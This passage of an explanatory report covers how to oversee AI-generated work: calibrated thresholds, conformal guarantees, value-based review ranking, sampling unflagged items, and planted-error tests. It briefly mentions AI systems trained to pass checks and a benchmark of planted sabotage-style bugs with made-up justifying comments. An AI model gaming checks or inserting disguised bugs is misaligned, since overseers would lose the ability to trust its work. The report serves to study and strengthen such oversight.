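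| Use the observed error rate, GPT-4 only | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Use the upper bound, three judges in sequence | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

Jung and colleagues set the confidence level at 90%, and the procedure met the target in about 90% of runs. Thresholds based on the observed rate met it only about half the time, as expected when aiming exactly at the target with no margin. Adding the margin only slightly reduced the number of items the system accepted, although using three judges also affected that number.

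### What the guarantee covers

*Trust or Escalate* guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets someone might draw, at least a target share of the accepted verdicts will agree with the majority of human annotators. It does not guarantee that those verdicts are correct, and the share is an average over everything accepted.

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. For each labelled item, the method records how badly the model scored the correct answer, for example as one minus the probability the model gave it. With 99 labelled items, it takes the 90th-smallest of these values as its limit. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose value is within that limit. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled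 items, the value for its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 values. The correct answer therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90 and being kept, however bad the model is.

A 90% guarantee of this kind applies across all questions, so more than 10% of the confident answers can still be wrong. Suppose that for 500 of 1,000 questions the method returns every possible answer, which always includes the right one but doesn't help identify it. For the other 500 it returns a single answer, and 400 of those are right. The sets contain the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 questions, as guaranteed, but a system that accepts the single answers has a 20% error rate. A team that wants to accept answers needs a guarantee about the accepted ones, which *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops within the conformal framework.

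Even when the average is right, most of the items in one group can be wrong. In *DelistBench*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models search the web to find out whether a company had announced the removal of its shares from a stock exchange by a certain date, and if so, when and why. They trained an error predictor on 600 records, chose a threshold on another 300 and tested it on a final 300. The target was an error rate of at most 5%, without an upper bound.

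Four of the five models met the target on the test records, and GPT-5.6 Luna missed it with an error rate of 6.8%. Gemini 3.6 Flash made 8 errors in 218 accepted records, or 3.7%. But the counts imply that all 8 errors were among the 18 records that involved an actual announcement, so almost half of those were wrong, while the other 200 correctly reported that nothing had happened. Across the five models, the error rate in accepted records of real events ranged from 44% to 71%.

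When one kind of item matters more than the rest, it needs its own threshold and enough labelled examples to support that threshold. If the checker made no errors on 18 examples, the upper bound on its error rate would still be about 15%.

### When a threshold stops being valid

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration set and that the same system scores them. The second condition is easy to break without noticing. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

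Eight small models with a 90% target averaged 90.2% on a set of difficult questions when they were calibrated and used with the same settings. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst mismatch gave 50.8%. The effect varied by model and dataset, and some mismatches did little harm or made the answer sets more cautious than necessary, so a team can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the most cautious threshold, though this makes the answer sets larger. A new model version can change the scores at least as much as a new setting, so a team needs to recalibrate the threshold with a new calibration set before relying on it.

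Calibration can also fail when a model sees other answers first. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model was calibrated while answering alone, then read other AI agents' answers before giving its own. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. This is another reason to keep earlier verdicts from a checker until it has recorded its own.

Changed inputs are sometimes less damaging. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. For larger changes, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to the calibration items that most resemble the new ones. This reweighting can't fix a threshold when the inputs are the same but the model's scores have changed.

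A second labelled sample, not used to choose the threshold, can reveal these problems. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that the system may not process documents without review if no threshold meets the requirements, and that nobody may relax the threshold after seeing its errors on the second sample.

### The Checking Problem

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much review a confidence score saves in financial paperwork. The study tested all 72 combinations of six workflows, four AI models and three ways of setting up the tool. Each combination ran three times, producing 5,093 scored elements in total.

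| Workflow | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying 12 fields from a fund document | 100% |
| Screening names against a reference list | 98.3% |
| Summarizing a filing, with sources | 96.4% |
| Classifying a client under EU investment rules | 88.9% |
| Comparing terms across four filings | 88.1% |
| Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions | 79.9% |

The summaries and comparisons used real filings, and a program generated the documents for the other four workflows. For the real filings, accuracy means only that the quoted passages or numbers appear in the source.

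Ahuja judged 72 configurations by two standards. The demonstration standard required getting everything right in one run on one case, and 57 passed. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy, identical output when repeated, at least 95% of quotations present in the source, and confidence scores with an AUC of at least 0.70. Only 32 met every criterion that applied to them. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but not the production standard, 22 fell short on accuracy and 15 on confidence. Three failed only because their output changed between runs, which can't be detected in a single run.

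Ahuja then asked how much of the output a person would have to read to keep the remaining errors below 1% of all elements. He chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. For comparison, the table also gives the share someone would have to read if they chose the threshold already knowing where the errors were.

| Set-up | Accuracy | AUC | Share to review | Share to review, with hindsight | Configurations that held the 1% target |
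|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | No scores | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 |
| With citations and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 48.8% | 40.0% | 17 of 20 |
| The same, plus a second pass to check its own work | 94.8% | 0.65 | 43.5% | 47.0% | 16 of 20 |

The plain tool had the highest accuracy, but a person still has to review all of its output because nothing in it shows which parts are safe to skip. It always met the target because of this full review. Asking for citations and confidence roughly halved the reading, even though the average AUC was below Ahuja's own standard of 0.70. The drop in accuracy across the set-ups was not statistically significant.

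The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool and reduced the amount of reading only a little further. The version without the self-check also missed the error target in 3 of 20 configurations, although Ahuja describes the self-check as the only set-up that missed it. A difference of one configuration is little evidence that the two differ.

The test sets are too small to show that any average-sized configuration keeps errors below 1%, even if it meets the target. An average configuration has about 71 scored elements, counting repeated runs separately, so the half used for testing has about 35. One missed error among 35 elements is an error rate of 2.9%, and even with no missed errors, the upper bound on the rate is about 8%. The study does support the claim that confidence scores can save a lot of reading.

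A threshold chosen after the errors are known looks better than it is, because it is fitted to those particular errors. Suppose 4 of 100 items are wrong, the target allows one error to remain, and the confidence scores are random. Someone who knows the answers can check items in score order and stop at the third error, which comes after about 61 items on average. The random scores then seem to save 39% of the work. A reviewer without the answers doesn't know how many errors remain, so can't tell when to stop.

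Ahuja concludes that hindsight understates the review needed by about 2.7 times, but that ratio comes from the plain tool, where the realistic figure is 100% and the hindsight figure is 37.5%. The hindsight figure is probably that low because some configurations turned out to have almost no errors and so needed no review, which nobody could have known beforehand. For the tool with citations and confidence, the ratio is about 1.2. With the self-check, the hindsight figure is higher than the realistic one, probably because some of the realistic thresholds sent too little to review and missed the target.

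Oni and colleagues' results show a similar gap between the true error rate and the estimate. In a typical run, the true rate fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 42% of the patients, but only someone who had all the correct answers could have known that. The method's estimate did not fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 56%. The true rate was 2.1% by then, so the estimate was conservative.

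Ahuja's study also uncovered a mistake that no threshold could have corrected. In one classification case, the client's figures fell just below every size limit, so the correct category was "retail", but the answer key treated the limits as met. Two models lost marks for the correct answer, and a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja had recalculated every statistic with a second program, but every check passed because the checks tested the arithmetic, not the key. The error was noticed only because a result looked implausible.

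A calibration set can contain the same kind of mistake. A team can claim an error rate below 1% if it finds no errors in 299 items, but if a label wrongly marks one correct item as an error, the team needs 473 items to make the same claim. If the label instead repeats the checker's mistake, a real error counts as a success and the upper bound on the error rate is too low. Ahuja now uses a program, where possible, to derive the answers a second time from the finished documents. No such independent check exists for answers that depend on a legal judgement.

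## Choosing which items a person reviews

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how much harm each error would do. A wrong date in a footnote may do no harm, while a wrong total in a budget can take days to undo. Reviewers with limited time should check the items where a review would prevent the most harm, which often aren't the items most likely to be wrong.

### What one look is worth

Looking at an item helps only if the item is wrong and the reviewer then repairs it. A person should therefore review an item when

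chance that it is wrong × chance of repair × harm avoided > cost of looking.

The harm avoided is the damage the error would do if it stayed in the work, minus the effort of repairing it. Both need the same unit, such as minutes of somebody's time. OpenAI uses a similar formula for review comments to decide whether a finding is worth showing, whereas this rule is for deciding whether any item, flagged or not, is worth opening.

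Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and the reviewer repairs 80% of the errors in the items they open.

| | Doubtful item | Important item |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Harm avoided | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Value of looking | 0.20 × 0.80 × 10 = 1.6 minutes | 0.02 × 0.80 × 600 = 9.6 minutes |
| Value minus the 3-minute cost | −1.4 minutes | +6.6 minutes |

The important item comes first, although it is only a tenth as likely to be wrong. The doubtful item is worth opening only if its chance of error is above 3 / (0.80 × 10), or 37.5%. For the important item, the threshold is about 0.6%.

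The checker's calibrated confidence gives the chance of error. A team can measure how long review takes and how often it repairs an error by giving reviewers items with known errors. Whoever will use the work has to estimate the harm an error would do. A rough estimate is usually enough, because harms vary so widely that sorting items into "ten minutes", "an hour" and "ten hours" captures most of the difference.

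### Ranking under a budget

When there isn't time for every item that passes the rule, the reviewer should start with the items that have the highest value per minute of checking. An item worth 12 minutes that takes 2 minutes to check comes before one worth 20 minutes that takes 10.

Ranking items by value per minute can go wrong when checks are long compared with the time available. Suppose a reviewer has 10 minutes left, and one item takes 6 minutes and is worth 12, while two others take 5 minutes each and are worth 9 each. A reviewer who follows the ranking checks the 6-minute item and has no time for either of the others, for a total of 12. Checking the other two would have given 18. Finding the best combination is called a knapsack problem. With hundreds of short checks, the ranking is good enough, because the most it can lose is the value of the first item that doesn't fit.

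In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker flagged 130, of which 35 were wrong. Suppose each check still takes 3 minutes, the repair rate is still 80%, and the 130 flagged claims divide as follows.

| Flagged claims | Number | Chance of error | Wrong | Harm avoided | Value of each look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures behind a decision | 10 | 10% | 1 | 10 hours | 48 minutes |
| Supporting figures | 40 | 25% | 10 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
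| Background details | 80 | 30% | 24 | 10 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

A reviewer with two hours can check 40 claims. If the claims are ranked by chance of error, the reviewer spends the two hours on background details, fixes 9.6 errors on average, and avoids 96 minutes of harm, which is less time than the review takes. If they are ranked by value, the reviewer checks the 10 decision figures and 30 of the supporting ones, and fixes only 6.8 errors but avoids 840 minutes of harm. Ranking by value leaves a slightly higher error rate after review, 4.3% instead of 4.0%, so a team that judges its review process by that rate alone will prefer the worse ranking.

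The rule also applies to claims without a flag. About 1.7% of the 870 unflagged claims are wrong. If that rate holds for the unflagged claims behind the decision, checking one is worth 0.017 × 0.80 × 600, or about 8 minutes. That is more than three times the value of checking a flagged background detail.

### Errors that a reviewer can't repair

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking that multiplies risk, ease of repair and seriousness, then divides by cost. They built 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. There were five kinds of error, including altered numbers, overstated scope and conclusions that didn't match the evidence. The researchers scored each kind for ease of repair and seriousness, and assigned every review the same cost.

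| With time to review 144 of the 720 answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers that remained after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Unreviewed errors, weighted by seriousness | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The study's basic measure is the number of wrong answers left unreviewed, and it was almost the same for both rankings. This is because 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of the 360 wrong answers, and both rankings came close to that limit. They differed in which wrong answers they selected. About 43 of those chosen by risk were repairable under the study's rules, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

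That gain comes partly from the study's design. Its repair rules always treat an altered number as repairable and an overstated scope as unrepairable, and the ranking's scores favour the same kinds of error. When Park and colleagues raised the scores behind ease of repair by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% against 88.1%).

The ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unread. In one run, it sent 93% of the altered numbers to review and none of the overstated claims. But a reviewer who can't correct an overstated claim can still delete it or warn the reader, and the study counted neither as a repair. A team that counts both will rank these claims higher.

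### Showing the reviewer where to look

A system can also make each review more valuable by making it quicker. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the benefits if errors make up 6% or more of the money paid. One way to reduce errors is to have experienced staff check cases before the state pays. The simulation used government audit records to compare two ways of directing those staff.

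| Assumption | Risk score | AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | A case that is likely to contain an error | A specific discrepancy in the case file |
| Time for a check | 10 minutes for each category, such as earned income | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk scores alone brought 25, and the two combined brought 26. In the combined method, staff checked all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched cases without flags. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both got below 6%, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

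Much of that difference in review time follows from the assumptions. The simulation assumed that 80% of flags are real, so 64% of the five-minute checks correct an error, or one correction every 8 minutes. A ten-minute category check that succeeds half the time takes at least 20 minutes per correction, even if every category contains an error. Chohlas-Wood varied the times and success rates, and the combination still took less time in most jurisdictions each time. But the simulation didn't use an AI tool. It created flags from the errors in the audit records, leaving some out at random and adding false ones.

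AI flags also miss some errors that even a faster or more accurate model wouldn't catch. If an applicant never mentions a job, for example, nothing in the file contradicts the application. In Massachusetts, AI flags alone found too few errors for the state to reach the target, and only the broader search of risky cases brought it below 6%. In five other states, flags alone were cheaper because staff started with the categories that had historically cost the most, whereas the risk score predicts whether a case has an error, not how much money the error involves.

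### When checking stops paying

So far a check has had a fixed length, but a reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. An error that gets through costs c minutes later, and repairing one now costs R minutes. If the chance of an error is q, the first minute of checking has a chance of about q/κ of finding it, which would save c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if q is above the break-even error rate,

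q† = κ / (c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, this is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

If the generator's error rate, q, is above the break-even rate, q†, the reviewer should keep checking a draft until the chance that it contains an undiscovered error has fallen to q†. This takes κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, which is about 12 minutes per draft for a generator that is wrong 10% of the time and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. In this model, a better generator therefore shortens the review but doesn't reduce the errors that remain until its own error rate falls below the break-even rate. The result is exact only if each draft has at most one important error and the chance of missing that error falls exponentially with review time.

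Underestimating the error rate q wastes more time than overestimating it. With these figures, and a generator that is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. A reviewer who believes it is ten times higher loses only about 7 minutes. Before skipping review altogether, a team needs about 3/q† checked drafts without an error, which is 352 here.

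Lijo then tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs with nine figures each. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure and was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so a full check breaks even when 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 minutes out of 600).

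In 120 reviews where the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked either everything or nothing 96% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at rates of 10% or more it always checked every figure. A partial check would sometimes have saved more time. A single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, because the model tended to pick suspicious figures. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup therefore saves 6.6 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.32 × 600 − 3), while a full check saves only 3.

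A false error rate did much more damage. When 30% of briefs contained an error but the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs kept a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no brief did. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified only reduced the number of briefs with a wrong figure from 9 to 7. The reviewer missed errors only when it didn't look up the source. This was one model following costs given in its instructions, and people may behave differently. But the result is a good reason to give an AI reviewer only error rates that somebody has measured on similar work.

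### Learning where people are needed

A new system has no measured error rates, and measuring them takes up some of the same review time. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) studied a related problem in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*. A company wants to estimate many averages, such as the average answer to each question in a survey. AI predictions are much cheaper than human answers, but the company doesn't know beforehand which predictions are poor.

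Let A be the variation in human answers to a question that the AI predictions leave unexplained. With n human answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n, so one more answer reduces it by about A/n². If two questions have 10 answers each and their values of A are 4 and 1, the next answer is worth 0.04 on the first question and 0.01 on the second. The gains become equal when the first question has twice as many answers. In general, the best number of answers is proportional to

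√(importance × A / cost of an answer).

The method starts with three human answers per question and estimates A for each question. It then repeatedly buys another answer for the question where the expected gain is largest. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives a question with few answers higher priority than its estimate alone would. Without this bonus, a question that looks easy by luck may get few further answers, and the mistake can go unnoticed.

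In simulations, Ye and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of an equal split with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. On a real survey of 68 questions, it needed at most 4.5% fewer, because an equal split was only about 10% worse than the ideal. The method improves averages but doesn't correct individual items, so its formula can't replace the review-value rule. A checking system can still use the bonus by reserving some reviews for kinds of items that people have rarely checked.

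### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best field evidence on using a machine's score to direct human attention comes from medicine. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every examination. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas.

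| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

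The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The 12% drop emphasized in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

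*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how strongly the cancers were concentrated among examinations with high scores. The last column of the table uses the paper's assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

| Score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
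|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

These figures are averages for all the reading at each score, so they don't show how many cancers the second radiologist added. The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from the routing and how much from the marks and visible scores.

AI software that scores mammograms was much better at picking out cancers that radiologists find at screening than those they miss. In the retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one. A team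 that tests its routing only on errors its reviewers already catch would overestimate how well the routing works.

Checking AI work differs from the trial in several ways. Most importantly, a radiologist still read every low-scoring examination, so the trial compared one reader with two, whereas nobody reads most of the low-scoring items in AI work. Hospitals also eventually learn about many missed cancers, because patients develop symptoms and registries record the diagnosis, while an error in a report may never be discovered. AI work, unlike a mammogram, may come from a system that was trained to pass a check. The trial used a single version of the software at a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, whereas an organization may change its generator several times a year. Finally, a missed cancer is always serious, so ranking by risk comes close to ranking by value, but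 the harm from errors in a report or a program varies much more from item to item.

### Items that always go to a person

The trial's radiologists didn't rely on the score alone. Two radiologists read each of the 306 examinations that the software failed to score. A woman who reported a lump came back for further tests, whatever her mammogram's score, unless the mammogram was clearly normal. Checking systems need similar rules for items whose score is missing or can't be trusted.

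| Item | Why a good score isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The checker couldn't finish examining it | The score covers only part of the item, or doesn't exist |
| The likely error leaves no trace in the evidence | The checker can't detect what the evidence doesn't contain, such as an applicant's unreported job |
| The specification doesn't settle it | Someone has to decide what the requirement means |
| It belongs to a kind with few reviewed examples | The score may be accurate on average and badly wrong for this kind |
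| An error would be very costly or irreversible | The break-even error rate is lower than any rate the team has demonstrated |

The last row follows from the rule. The important item at the start of this section is worth reviewing unless its chance of error is below about 0.6%. To show that with 95% confidence, a team must review 478 items of the same kind and find no errors. Until the team has that record, a high confidence score is not enough to skip the check.

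Every exception leaves less time for reviewing items chosen by the ranking, so a team should add up the hours before settling the list of exceptions. In the 1,000-claim example, if 50 claims bear directly on the decision and all of them need a person, checking them takes two and a half hours. A reviewer with two hours can't finish even those, so the team has to find more time or base the decision on fewer claims.

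## Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

A reviewer who reads only the flagged items can measure a checker's precision but not its recall, as the example of 1,000 claims showed. Every error the reviewer finds has a flag, so the checker seems to miss nothing.

A medical screening test seems to miss nobody if doctors examine only the patients who test positive. Statisticians call this verification bias. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 result by Begg and Greenes that any estimate has to allow for how the first test's results affected who was examined.

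Adding checkers doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of choosing studies for a literature review. All four original workflows rejected the same 209 records, 18.5% of the total, so nobody read those in full. A later AI run kept 13 of them, 2 of which turned out to deserve a full reading.

### Sampling the unflagged pile

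A direct way to estimate these errors is to have someone read a random sample of the unflagged items as carefully as the flagged ones. In the example, 15 of the 870 unflagged claims are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about 3.4 errors (200 × 15/870).

Suppose the reviewer finds 3 errors. That is an error rate of 1.5%, or about 13 errors in the whole pile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, or 3 to 38 errors.

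If the reviewer finds no errors in the sample of 200, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5%, so the pile could still contain about 13 errors. That limit drops to 11 when we account for the sample being almost a quarter of the pile. If the pile contained 15 errors, the reviewer would find none in the sample only about 2% of the time.

To estimate the errors in the whole report, the reviewer scales up each pile separately.

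| | Claims | Claims read | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 130 | 130 | 35 | 35 |
| Unflagged | 870 | 200 | 3 | 3/200 × 870 ≈ 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 38 | 48 |

The estimated error rate is 4.8%, close to the true 5%. Dividing the 38 errors by the 330 claims read would give 11.5%, which is far too high because the reviewer read all of the suspicious claims but less than a quarter of the rest. The checker's estimated recall is 35/48, or 73%, but given the interval for the unflagged pile, it could be from 48% to 92%. Correcting the 38 known errors leaves about 10, a residual error rate of 1.0%.

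The same weighting works with many piles. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature survey, had a second reader check 122 of 591 excluded records, with at least two from each of 41 categories of exclusion. Seven of the 122 (5.7%) should have been included. Small categories were overrepresented in the sample, and weighting by category size lowered the estimate to 4.5% (0.7% to 8.4%). This implies about 21 more wrongly excluded records among those nobody reread. The survey had kept so many records that its estimated recall was still 98.6%.

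A low error rate can still mean many errors in a very large set of records. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) sampled 200 of the 980,323 records that its first screening step had excluded and found none that belonged in the review. The upper bound on the error rate is again 1.5%, but here that allows about 14,600 missed records, almost as many as the 14,767 the review included. The sample can't rule out that the screening missed about half of the relevant literature.

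It also helps to work out whether the estimated errors could change a conclusion. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) found one wrongly excluded record in a sample of 207, which projects to about nine among the 1,860 that nobody rechecked. About four of those nine would probably have qualified for the review. Four more studies would not affect most of the review's findings, but they could reverse one that rests on 42 of 83 studies.

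### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers use the same kind of sample when a lawsuit requires one side to hand over its relevant documents. Software sorts the collection, and the lawyers read a random sample of the documents it rejected. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is called elusion.

Low elusion doesn't imply high recall. If a review finds 500 relevant documents and leaves another 500 among 99,000 rejected ones, elusion is only about 0.5%, but the review has missed half of the relevant documents.

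ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can also overestimate recall, because the estimate relies on the reviewers' own decisions being correct. Suppose the reviewer in the 1,000-claim example recognizes only 28 of the 35 flagged errors. If the sample correctly implies 15 errors in the unflagged pile, recall for the whole process appears to be 28/(28 + 15), or 65%. The true figure is 28/50, or 56%, because the reviewer mistook the other 7 flagged errors for correct claims. ACEDS recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed, whether they judged them relevant or not.

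People outside the process may have trouble getting these figures. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, a federal court in California treated a generative AI review tool as an ordinary form of technology-assisted review, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* reports that the court rejected the plaintiffs' demands for more information because such demands must be based on a specific deficiency, not just speculation. It advises parties who want figures such as elusion estimates to have the agreed protocol require them beforehand. Buyers of AI work could require such figures in their contracts.

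### Longer documents and the same sample

A sample of 200 claims measures an error rate about equally well whether it comes from 870 claims or 87,000. But finding no errors in the sample is much weaker evidence that the document contains none when the document is much longer. If 15 unflagged claims were wrong, a sample of 200 would miss all of them 2% of the time if there were 870 unflagged claims, and 71% of the time if there were 8,700.

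Bańka and Chudziak measured this effect on documents they assembled from labelled claims in fact-checking datasets. As in the earlier 40-claim example, each faulty document contained two false claims, and the check covered five claims chosen at random. As documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of faulty documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%. With half of all documents faulty, the chance that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% for an unchecked document. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so someone who watched only that number would think quality was improving.

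Raising the number of checks from 3 to 10 helped, but not enough. Among documents with 5 false claims out of 80, the share that passed fell from 82% to 50%. Document length mattered much less when the number of errors grew with it. If a fifth of the claims in a faulty document were false, the chance that a passing document was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as documents got longer.

If a reviewer checks *b* of a document's *n* claims, and *f* of the *n* are false, the chance of missing every error is roughly e^(−bf/n) when *b* is small compared with *n*. If *f* stays the same, a document with twice as many claims needs twice as many checks to keep that chance constant. The experiments used the datasets' own labels instead of a human reviewer, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test real reviewing.

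### Planting known errors

Sampling takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. A quicker way to estimate recall is to plant errors in a copy of the work and count how many the checker flags. If it flags 30 of 40 planted errors, its estimated recall is 75%. If it also flags 35 real errors, the work should contain about 35/0.75, or 47, real errors, of which the checker missed about 12. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% interval for recall is 59% to 87%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 40 and 60.

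*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for published AI papers this way. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of its 316 findings. Dividing 263 by 0.6 gives about 438 mistakes, or 7.3 per paper instead of the 4.4 found. The paper doesn't make this calculation, but it suggests its counts may be conservative.

A planted error should count as caught only if a finding describes it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing code for computer chips. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the faulty modules as faulty but correctly explained only 41%. A person also needs to check findings that match no planted error, because some will be real. In the second-model experiment described earlier, Song counted every such finding as a false alarm, which makes a reviewer's precision look lower than it is.

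### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The calculation works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and they are often easier to find. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 chip designs. Each design had one version with a real bug written by an AI model and another with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models that reviewed them missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). A team that relied on the planted bugs would underestimate the miss rate for real bugs by a factor of three. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, while an AI model's own bug sits in code generated to look right. The gap was much larger for Dong's Python functions, described earlier.

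Planted errors can also leave out an entire kind of mistake. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a check for AI agents that write scientific papers. For every number, the agent supplies a short program that calculates it from the raw data, and the system runs that program after each edit. When the check ran automatically, none of the 138 planted errors survived. It caught 14 of 16 errors that agents had made on their own. In the other two, the agent's program calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the text, such as a count of 14 data series where only 12 were distinct. The planted errors couldn't expose this weakness because all of them were in numbers with correct programs. Nguyen and Bagci acknowledge that this choice of errors favours their check.

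The problem with real errors is that someone has to find and label them correctly. In Mahmud's original set of 120 designs, six supposed bugs were quirks of the simulator, and they made up half of the "missed" bugs until Mahmud removed them. *Tricky²* (2026), a set of programs with both human and AI bugs, uses planted AI bugs because collecting natural ones at scale was not feasible.

A reasonable compromise is to grade planted errors by realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) plants bugs in machine-learning code and grades them from 1 to 5. Bugs with the lowest grade are overt sabotage, with made-up comments to justify them, and those with the highest grades look like honest mistakes. If a checker's recall falls as realism rises, its average recall on planted errors probably overstates its recall on real ones. A team that also samples the work its checker didn't flag can model new planted errors on the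 ones it finds there, since the checker missed those.

### Estimating the total from two checkers

Another method compares what two checkers found. Ecologists use it to count animals: they mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, gives the mathematician George Pólya's version for text, from 1975. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the total is about

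ab / c.

The first proofreader found *c* of the *b* errors that the second one found, so the first one's recall is about c/b. Dividing *a*, the number of errors the first one found, by that recall gives an estimate of the total.

Nguyen and Bagci's recalculation check, for example, found 14 of the 16 errors, and an AI auditor found 12. Together they found all 16, so they had 10 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 14 × 12 / 10 = 16.8, or about one error that neither found. The agreement with 16 only mildly supports the method, because people had rechecked just some of the numbers, including all the correct ones that the recalculation check had flagged.

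With small counts it is better to use Chapman's version,

(a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1,

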